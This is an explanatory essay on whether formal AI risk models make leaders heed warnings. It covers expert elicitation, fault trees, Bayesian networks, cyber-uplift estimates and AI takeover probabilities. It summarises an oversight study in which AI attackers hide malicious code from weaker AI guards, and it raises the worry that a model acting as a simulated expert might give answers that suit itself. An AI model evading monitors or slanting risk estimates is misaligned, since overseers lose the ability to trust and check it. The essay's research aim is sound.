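# Whether formal risk methods make decision makers heed warnings about dangerous AI

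## What it means to heed a warning

Warnings about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) take two broad forms. A structured risk model breaks the way a harm could happen into parts, gives each part a probability or a frequency, and combines them by a stated rule. Expert judgment is an assessment that a knowledgeable person or group makes without deriving it from an explicit model. Building a model takes time and money, and one argument for the expense is that officials and heads of AI companies will act on a model's estimate when they would dismiss an opinion. Almost nobody has tested this directly on AI, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, intelligence services, weather offices and older hazardous industries.

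In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in a podcast interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He asked AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He also admitted that few people shared his view (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

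Christiano's 10% was a judgment. If a model had produced the same number, would anyone in a position to stop the work have been more likely to stop it? A style of warning that made leaders act on everything would be no improvement, because acting and waiting both carry risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

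### From hearing to acting

A warning is a message that a specified harm may occur, sent to someone with the power to act. To heed it is to change a decision because of it. The person must receive the warning, believe it, judge it worth acting on, and act. A warning can fail at any of these four steps, and warners do not always aim for the last. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) describes experts in the coronavirus pandemic who were satisfied to be "heard and understood" and did not press officials to accept, prioritise or act on their advice.

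Even receiving a warning is less simple than it looks. In *Worse, Not Better?*, a paper on conflict prevention in the European Union, Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011) complain that inquiries into missed threats look for early signs of danger but rarely check whether anyone turned those signs into a deliberate message, whether the message reached the person who could act, and whether that person understood it as a warning. This is a problem for AI because so many of the warnings are public, and a lecture or podcast may have a large audience that doesn't include a particular minister.

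Someone can believe a warning without judging it worth acting on, because warnings can make more than one kind of claim. In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) separate claims about knowledge, relevance and action, and note that warnings mix these in varying amounts. Christiano's warning made all three: a takeover has roughly a 10% chance, weak security at the labs is a problem for American national security, and the labs should stop a particular kind of work now. Someone who accepts the probability but rejects the request believes the warning without heeding it.

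According to Brante and colleagues, officials weigh how grave the harm would be, how soon it would come, whether a response could work, and whether its costs are proportionate. They add that an organisation that responded to every warning would end in paralysis or failure. Time is also lost after the judgment. People who receive emergency alerts almost always delay before protecting themselves, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). Governments delay too, and Brante and colleagues observe that the best time to use a preventive measure usually comes before there is political support for it.

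These distinctions matter because studies measure different steps. Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, surveyed 1,364 New Zealanders about an imaginary windstorm. Half read a conventional warning, which gave the expected wind speed, and half read one that described the damage the wind would do. The second group felt more threatened, worried more and understood the likely effects better, but did not intend to do any more about the storm than the first group.

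Intention is only a stand-in for action, and other survey experiments with imaginary storms have found that descriptions of damage do raise it. A field experiment with real weather is therefore better evidence. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, as summarised by PreventionWeb, compared the same two kinds of warning with randomly assigned participants and found no difference in how many people changed their behaviour. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event. Neither result predicts whether a chief executive would halt a training run, since that decision is very different from a householder's preparations for a gale. They do show that a more vivid message can change belief without changing action. A survey that finds officials rate a model-based report as more credible has measured their beliefs, not whether they would act on the report.

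### Three comparisons in one question

The question "Model or expert judgment?" combines at least three choices: whether the estimate came from a computation or a person, whether it is given as a number or in words, and whether it shows its parts or only an overall verdict. Computation, numbers and a breakdown usually go together, but not always. Christiano's 10% is a person's overall verdict given as a number. A week before the interview, he had opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) recorded in *Driverless*. That was much the same verdict in words, but it covered three years instead of one, so comparing the two statements is not a clean test of numbers against words. A panel of experts who estimate each link in a chain of events produces numbers and a breakdown without a computer. A forecasting program may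 print a single figure that nobody can trace to its origins.

Decision makers differ in which sources they trust. Meyer reports that in foreign affairs many of them trust secret intelligence from human sources over expert judgment built on open sources, while others prefer indicators and econometric models. Human judgment and formal models also overlap, because a calculated probability depends on human choices about what to count and which conditions will stay the same. Laboratory experiments on trust in algorithms test the effect of the source most directly. In the cleanest of them, researchers show people the same estimate and change only whether they attribute it to a person or a machine.

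The standard example of the difference between warnings in words and warnings in numbers is an American intelligence estimate of 1951, which called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to found the profession of intelligence analysis, asked colleagues on the board that had approved the phrase what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1 to 4 (20%) up to 4 to 1 (80%). The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff retells the story in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012) and argues that leaders who read such a phrase differently might take very different actions. Studies of serving officials and the long record of intelligence warnings are the most useful evidence for comparing words with numbers. Disaster warnings also help, because the forecast usually comes from a model whether the warning uses numbers or words,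 so they show the effect of changing the message while the science stays the same.

The remaining comparison, between a visible breakdown and an overall verdict, is closest to what advocates of structured AI risk models have in mind, but it has the least evidence. Christiano's interview shows what a breakdown would add. Besides the 10%, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. These numbers can't simply be divided to give a chance of about 30% that superintelligence, if it comes, leads to takeover. The one-in-three figure assumes that developers do not slow down, while the 10% allows for the chance that they might, and he said the risk is significantly higher without a slowdown. A model would have to state the condition attached to each number and the rule for combining them, so a sceptic could dispute one step without rejecting the whole model. Whether decision makers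 care about this is a separate question, and most of what is known comes from the histories of nuclear reactors, spaceflight and epidemics, where formal analysis and professional judgment addressed the same danger.

### When it pays to act

Whether someone should act on a warning depends on the probability of the harm, the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss. The simplest tool for weighing them is the cost-loss rule, which comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and avoids a loss of 200. Acting costs 10 whatever happens, while doing nothing costs, on average, 200 multiplied by the probability of the harm. The two are equal when the probability is 10/200, or 5%, so acting is better above 5% and doing nothing is better below it. In general, the rule is to act when the probability p is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss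 it avoids. Forecasters have used the rule for decades, and *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) still cites it as the basis of work on what forecasts are worth.

Under the rule, a person can fully believe a warning and still be right to do nothing. At a probability of 2%, the expected loss in the example is 4, so a precaution that costs 10 is not worth taking.

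Two people can also accept the same probability and rightly part ways. Imagine that a safety pause costs a company 10, that an accident would cost the company itself 50, and that the same accident would cost the public 200. The company's threshold is 20% and the public's is 5%. Give both of them Christiano's 10%, and a regulator acting for the public should want the pause while the company, by its own accounts, should not. Neither has misread the warning. (That the company's accounts leave out most of the harm is a good argument for giving the decision to somebody else, but it is a different argument from saying that the company failed to listen.)

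The rule in this form also assumes that the precaution works. If it would prevent only a tenth of the loss, then spending 10 prevents a loss of 20 instead of 200, and the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. This assumption matters a great deal for AI because the loss from a takeover would be so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any cost, and people who accept the probability end up arguing about whether a given step would help. The head of one laboratory might believe Christiano and still refuse to pause alone because rivals would carry on. That could be a bad argument, but it is an answer to the warning. Christiano's own case for a pause includes claims of this sort. He says that better security would take at least months, and that if labs wait until later to slow down, an adversary could steal their work and race ahead.

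Early action also means false alarms. Suppose there are a hundred separate warnings, each with a true probability of 10%, and that acting still costs 10 and a loss still costs 200. Someone who acts on all of them pays 1,000, and about ninety times nothing would have happened anyway. Someone who ignores them all suffers about ten losses, which cost 2,000. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same arithmetic to Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour costs $60, at $10 each, and the three sheep at risk are worth $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. As many as 90% of his shouts could then be false. The actual share depends on the probabilities he faces, and is 45% if they are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

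Roulston and Smith worked out what a warner should do if listeners respond less as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, precautions cost very little and the share of people who comply equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning. The best threshold then rises from near zero to about 58%. Studies of disaster warnings have tested whether people actually tire of false alarms in this way. If they do, a warner who wants to be useful over many years has a reason to stay silent about some dangers that would justify action.

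A single outcome is weak evidence of whether anyone was right. Fischhoff describes a 2005 survey, taken while avian flu was spreading, in which public health experts mostly put the chance of efficient human-to-human transmission within three years at about 10%. It did not happen, which was the likely result for anyone who had said 10%. Given the death rate they expected, a 10% chance was still plenty of reason for concern. But people can hold an apparent false alarm against those who acted on it. Meyer notes that in early 2020 many people still remembered the accusation that Britain had overreacted to swine flu in 2009.

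Ignoring a warning and reasonably declining to act on it look the same from outside, because the decision doesn't change in either case. The difference is whether the person weighed the warning. Someone who weighed it and declined to act can say roughly what probability they accept, what the precaution would cost, and what would change their mind, while someone who ignored it cannot, or makes up the reasons afterwards. These answers don't settle the matter, since anyone can defend inaction by naming a large enough cost. Minutes, memos and analyses from before the outcome are better evidence than later testimony. The warner's position needs the same scrutiny, because the warner seldom pays for the precaution. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that issuing a warning also passes some of the responsibility to the recipient, who may see it as a way to deflect blame.

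### What would show that the form mattered

Showing that the form of a warning made a difference requires two warnings with the same content but different forms, one of which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.

The first is the hardest to secure. In March 2020 a model from Imperial College London had great influence on British policy, which makes it an obvious example of a model changing government policy. But Meyer attributes the effect partly to the sense it gave leaders of how deaths would develop under each policy they were discussing, which is additional content. We cannot tell from this episode whether experts who set out the same comparison without a model would have had as much influence. The messenger can also confuse the comparison. Meyer finds that the most effective warners tend to have earlier personal contact with the decision maker and a good record.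 If a trusted adviser brings the model and a stranger brings the opinion, policy may change only because leaders listen to people they know.

Researchers can hold content fixed only up to a point, because a breakdown shows where a 10% estimate came from and which parts are weak, and a sensible person may give the estimate more weight for that reason. Showing officials the same 10% with and without its breakdown is a fair test of whether the breakdown changes decisions, but it cannot separate officials who checked the breakdown from those who were merely impressed by it. To do that, a researcher would have to plant a flaw in some of the breakdowns and see whether the officials' decisions changed.

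Outside experiments, no one can observe what a decision maker would otherwise have done. The next best evidence is a case in which a leader does nothing after hearing an opinion that a danger exists, then acts after seeing a model that gives the same danger about the same probability, with no new accident, election or budget in between to explain the change.

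## How a structured AI risk estimate is made

AI risk models contain a good deal of opinion, which matters when comparing how leaders respond to opinions and to models. Their builders have little data on harms that AI has caused, so they ask experts for many of the numbers and combine the answers by a stated rule.

### From one estimate to a panel's

Christiano's 10% is the simplest kind of estimate, one person's judgment. Listeners can ask for his reasons but can't recompute the number, and anyone who disagrees can do little more than offer a different one.

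Structured expert elicitation uses a set procedure to collect and combine probability estimates from many experts. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which dates from the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts see what the others think and may revise their answers, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway them.

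*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries. Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. For each of 24 kinds of risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, if organisations carried on as they were. If governments and companies took sensible, cost-effective precautions, the panel still put five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

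This is much more than one person's hunch. But the panel was drawn from people who work on AI and its harms, who may worry more than most, and averaging their answers doesn't correct for that. The figures also come without a rule for combining them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all the same catastrophe under different names, it would be 10%. A minister would need an account of how the harms come about to know which figure is closer to the truth.

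### Trees and networks

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into two jobs: laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They insist that an AI system's score on a capability test is an input to such a model, not a measure of risk. For example, a system that can write malicious software causes harm only when someone uses it against a target whose defences fail.

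Engineers have long drawn these steps as trees, most famously in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear plants. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND or OR. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an attacker must get into a network, which works 40% of the time, AND then run malicious code there, which works 50% of the time. Both steps succeed 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. Now suppose the attacker can try two independent ways in, tricking an employee (which works 30% of the time) OR exploiting a software flaw (20%). Both fail 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, so the attacker gets in 44% of the time.

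An event tree works forwards from one event, such as a stolen password, and splits at each point where a defence may hold or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

Trees suit machines whose parts engineers have designed and whose failures they can list. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such design to work from, because training fits a model's billions of internal values to data and nobody chooses each one.

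A Bayesian network is a more flexible diagram. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as how well an AI system writes malware, and has a probability for each possible state. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the chances of the second. When analysts get new evidence about one node, they can use it to update their estimates for the rest of the network. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can write reliable malware, and that an attack has a 40% chance of success if it can and a 10% chance if it can't. The overall chance of success is 19%. If the system then passes a test that 80% of capable systems and 20% of incapable ones would pass, the probability that it is capable rises to 0.24/0.38, or 63%, and the attack's chance of success rises to 29%.

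### Six steps to a figure in dollars

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combine these tools into a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and have tested the method mainly on cybercrime.

They started by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists allowed 560 combinations. They kept the few that looked realistic, had happened often enough to leave some data, and gave AI a way to help the attacker.

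Step two breaks each scenario into four quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely each stage of the attack is to work, and how much damage a success does. Analysts must judge how finely to divide the stages. Finer divisions give experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer, but two experts may picture different attacks when answering, and their combined figures may then not match any attack that could really happen.

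The third step estimates all this for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The researchers have the most data for this step, including past attack rates, case histories and incident reports, and an expert reviews the result. To test this review, they falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending the set to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is a small version of the planted-flaw test that researchers could try on officials. It shows that a breakdown lets a specialist catch errors, but it involved only one specialist and no officials.

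The fourth step is to pick indicators of what AI can do. These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that let researchers compare AI systems cheaply.

The fifth step estimates uplift, the increase in an attacker's success or reach due to AI help. No data connect a benchmark score to the success of real attacks, so experts estimate the connection. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal gang with full use of an AI system is to produce the malware it needs, if a certain task is the hardest that the system can solve. Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with the others, and answers again. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts repeat this for about five levels of AI ability and for most of the quantities in the model, so a single scenario can take up to a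 month of part-time work.

In the last step, the researchers turn the experts' answers into an estimate of total yearly loss. They fit a Beta distribution to each probability. This is a curve that covers only the range from 0 to 1 and can lean towards either end. An estimate of "60%, and very probably between 45% and 75%" becomes a curve that peaks near 60%. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing one value at random from every curve, calculating the yearly loss those values imply, and repeating this many times. The researchers can use the spread of results to make claims of the form "there is an X% chance that expected yearly damage is above $Y".

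That spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values. It leaves out most of the risk from rare, enormous losses, and the researchers acknowledge that their totals are probably too low where such losses matter.

### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, criminals attack companies in four steps: they break in, take over an administrator's account, spread through the network and lock the files. Without AI, they make 20 attempts a year, the steps succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and each successful attack costs its victim $50 million. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.03 × $50 million, or $30 million a year.

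With AI help, experts expect 30 attempts and success probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.35 for the four steps. No step's probability rises by more than 0.1, but the expected loss more than triples to $94.5 million. The last two columns show the results with all four AI-assisted probabilities lowered by 0.1 and then raised by 0.1.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, steps 0.1 lower | With AI, steps 0.1 higher |
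|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3.0% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 13.2% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.6 | 1.89 | 0.75 | 3.97 |
| Expected yearly loss | $30 million | $94.5 million | $37.5 million | $198 million |

An error of 0.1 is easy to make about an attack that nobody has yet seen, and here it changes the answer by a factor of more than five. In the low case, AI does not make an attempt more likely to succeed, and the loss rises only because there are more attempts.

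The difference could reverse a decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost $60 million a year and remove everything that AI adds to the loss. On the central estimates it saves $64.5 million, slightly more than it costs. On the low estimates it saves only $7.5 million, and on the high ones about $168 million, nearly three times its cost. A leader would be right to ask how sure the analysts are about step three, because that estimate is what some experts thought after discussing it.

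An adviser could therefore truthfully describe the $94.5 million as either the output of a risk model or the view of a panel of specialists. If leaders respond only to the first description, they are responding partly to the label.

Breaking the estimate into steps is still useful because it lets a sceptic dispute one step at a time. The model can also be shown to be wrong, which is rarely true of an opinion. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times as much damage. If damage doesn't change in later years, the model's builders have to revisit their estimates.

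### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state stealing missile designs from a defence contractor. They measured AI ability with two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

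To estimate uplift, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked through one scenario, in which a gang locks and steals the data of a small or medium-sized business and demands a ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

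With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was even higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Depending on the scenario, the increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success or costlier damage, and no single cause stood out.

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to lower the risk. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers noticed that the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which alone lowers the average when the baseline has a long tail of large losses. Some of the apparent fall is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

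On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

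The humans' estimates were not fully reliable either. One person, apparently without noticing the baseline they were supposed to build on, gave a figure a third as large. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. The nine also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable systems.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think the models can help to rank risks and show where defences would do most good. A minister who refused to act on one of these dollar figures alone would therefore be following the researchers' advice. The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, whatever safeguards its developer has added, and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions push the estimates up, while leaving out some scenarios and rare disasters pushes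 the total down.

Cybercrime risk is easier to estimate because there are decades of incident reports. Biological weapons have little such history, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes Delphi-style elicitation of expert judgment as the critical source of uplift estimates for them. Risk models therefore probably rely most on judgment for the dangers where warnings matter most.

### Networks that track a threshold

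Someone still has to decide how large a dollar figure is too large. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that these thresholds rest on words like "meaningful" and "significant", which readers can interpret differently. They propose a Bayesian network that estimates the probability that AI has crossed a given threshold.

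The SaferAI researchers also use a Bayesian network, but to combine the estimates for one attack. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, start from the threshold. They take a statement such as "AI has shifted attackers' methods faster than defences can cope" and split it into measurable variables. Their example is phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The nodes include the quality of AI-written messages, the rise in the number of attacks and the strength of detection tools. The arrows lead to a node for the threshold, which could have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

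An expert's estimate counts as if it came from a certain number of past cases, so its influence shrinks as real cases are added. If experts put the success rate of some attack at 30% and their opinion is worth 20 cases, it counts as 6 successes in 20. If investigators later find 30 successes in 50 real attacks, the combined rate is 36 in 70, or about 51%. With little data, the result stays close to the experts' estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that security firms, whose reports would feed such a network, may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against.

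A working network would let officials work out which single improvement in AI would bring the threshold closest, or which defence would push it furthest away. This would suit a regulator who must watch a danger for years, whereas the SaferAI method is better suited to estimating what one kind of attack would cost. But the phishing network is a sketch of how the parts would fit together, and it doesn't yet give a probability that anyone could act on. Larger networks are also limited in practice by the number of probabilities they need, which grows very quickly as each node depends on more of the others. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten others needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

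Jackson and colleagues concede that statistics cannot draw the line between tolerable and intolerable risk, which is for society to decide. They add that a threshold means little unless someone has tied it to a decision, such as halting development or restricting a release. A threshold tied in advance to a stated action is a pre-agreed trigger, and a probability from a network could be one way to set it off.

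### What the modellers doubt

Researchers from both camps later wrote a paper together, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance. Its list of unsolved problems is a fair guide to the objections a well-informed sceptic could raise with a leader who receives one of these models.

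The hardest problem is validating the estimate. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. In an uplift trial, for example, researchers give novices a hacking task, let some of them use an AI system, and measure the difference in performance. The result can test one step in the sequence of events being modelled. Modellers can also vary each input and see whether the conclusions change, though stable conclusions may still be wrong.

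Steps in an attack are correlated, but most current models treat them as independent. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every such connection takes a lot of work, since five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45. In the illustrative example, if errors in the four step estimates are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average loss stays at $94.5 million. If the experts instead misjudged AI in the same direction at every step, and were equally likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, the loss is either $37.5 million or $198 million, and the average is about $118 million. Ignoring the correlation would therefore understate both the range and the average. The SaferAI method accounts for some of the correlation by drawing all of one expert's estimates together in each run of the simulation, but it does not, for instance, let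 the number of attackers rise when attacks become more likely to succeed.

Participants also suspected that many current models give only a lower bound on total risk, because each covers a few of a vast number of possible scenarios. Under the cost-loss rule, a lower bound above the threshold for acting is a strong reason to act. A lower bound below the threshold doesn't show whether to act, but an official could easily take it as reassurance. A model can therefore weaken a warning if its builders don't say what they left out.

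Workshop participants disagreed about using language models to simulate experts. Human specialists who understand both AI and a field such as biology are scarce and expensive, while a language model can produce thousands of estimates at little cost. Some participants distrusted such a new and untested method, while others badly wanted to know whether it could work. The paper also raises a problem of circularity, because the language model estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A future system that recognised the purpose of the exercise might give answers that suited it.

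The workshop paper warns that policymakers may trust simulated experts' estimates less than those of human forecasters, even if the two perform equally well, because human judgment has an institutional legitimacy that automated systems may lack. It suggests combining the two, with people overseeing the machine's estimates. The workshop did not test this prediction about policymakers. If it is right, using simulated experts would be the cheapest way to build more risk models but would also make those models less persuasive, and modellers would have a reason to understate the machine's role.

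## Three views on what makes leaders act

Whether a structured risk model is worth the effort depends on why leaders ignore warnings. If opinions are too easy to brush aside, a model should help. If leaders distrust models, or would be wise to, a model may waste effort or even do harm. If they understand the danger but have strong reasons to carry on, the form of the warning will hardly matter. Most defenders of these views write about AI, but the political scientist Richard Betts made the classic case for the third in 1978, writing about wars and surprise attacks.

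### Structure makes a warning harder to dismiss

Companies that build the most advanced AI accept some risk of catastrophe each time they release a system, whether or not anyone estimates it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) starts from this fact and argues that companies and regulators should set risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. In the paper's example, a company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses it to acquire a biological weapon. A chief executive who has seen that estimate can no longer treat the release as free of risk.

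Numerical estimates also let decision makers compare AI with other dangers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths or dollars of damage, set the same limit for both, and spend its safety budget consistently. Regulators in other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation rules allow failures that would bring down an aircraft no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year is a thousand times the higher British figure, for a far worse harm. An official who enforces the nuclear limit would find it hard to justify accepting that risk from AI.

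Anyone can make that comparison with Christiano's number, but that number is an opinion. Analysts can check a model's parts against evidence, so a model should add a reason to believe the AI side of the comparison. Touzet and colleagues also value a breakdown that shows where AI adds most to the danger, because that is where a safeguard should go. A minister with that breakdown can decide on a safeguard, which is a smaller and more practical decision than whether to believe in an AI catastrophe.

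The timing of the limit also matters, because once a product is finished and rivals are close, a company has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues want companies to choose their limits "in advance" so that they cannot adjust their standards "in hindsight". If the estimated risk then exceeds the limit, the directors have to add safeguards or sign off on visibly breaking their own rule.

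A limit on risk can affect decisions in two ways. In most industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with the limit, and, if the estimate is too high, adds safeguards and estimates again. Alternatively, the limit can help to set a capability threshold. Suppose a company will accept a rise of up to one percentage point in the yearly chance of a biological attack. Using a risk model, it estimates that an AI system that can explain published methods would add 0.3 points, and one that can guide a novice through the laboratory work would add 2 points. The company would set its threshold between those two capabilities, and from then on would only need to test what its systems can do.

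Koessler and colleagues hope that risk thresholds will get risk estimates "actually acted upon" rather than merely produced. So even these advocates don't expect a risk model to move anyone without a commitment to act on it. Because AI risk estimates are still unreliable, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. A company whose risk model implied that it needed a stricter capability threshold could keep its current one if it had good reason to distrust the model.

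A binding limit also tempts companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues admit that the process is subjective enough for a company to reach the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate how much AI would help an attacker devise a biological weapon, acquire the agent, multiply it, prepare it and release it, without any of them seeing the total. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed beforehand when deciding whether to certify a release.

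### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants to apply this thinking to the risk that superintelligent AI will escape human control. He and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call the probability of this the "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) takes the name from a story about the physicist Arthur Compton, which it calls apocryphal. In the story, Compton and his colleagues put the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000, and Compton supported the 1945 test because of that estimate. Even if the story is true, the calculation reassured people enough to go ahead, so it doesn't show that a risk estimate can persuade people to stop a project.

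In May 2025 Tegmark told the *Guardian* that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate the constant, and that a figure on which several of them agreed would create the political will for international safety rules. This is the clearest statement of the hope that a calculation will move leaders to act where opinions have failed. Engels and colleagues illustrate how widely those opinions differ by contrasting the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers the probability negligible, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put it at 10–20%.

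The study tested a plan that several AI companies have considered, in which a weaker AI system that people trust supervises a stronger one. Researchers set AI systems against each other in four games. In one, an attacker hides malicious behaviour in a computer program and a guard tries to spot it. They gave each system a rating for each role, like a chess rating, and calculated what would happen if a trusted system checked a slightly stronger one, that one checked a stronger one still, and so on. Every check has to succeed, and five checks that each work 90% of the time all work only 59% of the time.

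When the last system was 400 rating points ahead of the first guard (a gap at which the stronger chess player would win about 91% of games), the chain of checks succeeded 9.4% to 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. The best result came from a debate game in which a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. These results are discouraging, but they are not estimates of the Compton constant, and Engels and colleagues don't present them as such. The games are simple, the attackers deceived because the researchers told them to, and real checks might fail together. Engels and colleagues expect the method to give a usable estimate only after researchers apply it to realistic forms of supervision.

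They also show how a small, constant risk adds up. If each round of supervision fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance drops below a half after 69 rounds. At 10%, it does so after seven rounds, which would take seven years if a new system arrived every year, or seven months if one arrived every month. Someone who hears only "a 10% risk" could easily miss this. The calculation also suggests a possible action, because slowing the rounds down gives people more time even if nobody can lower p.

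### Leaders discount models, and often should

The most thorough attack on probabilities of this kind is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. They begin by arguing that a minister who restricts people because of a forecast must be able to explain it to them, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race needn't give reasons, because others can decline the bet. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would impose immediate costs on particular people and companies because of a speculative future danger.

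A forecaster might justify a probability by pointing to past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

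A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity strike the Earth, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts. They can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance.

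Estimates of the risk from AI therefore have to rest on judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

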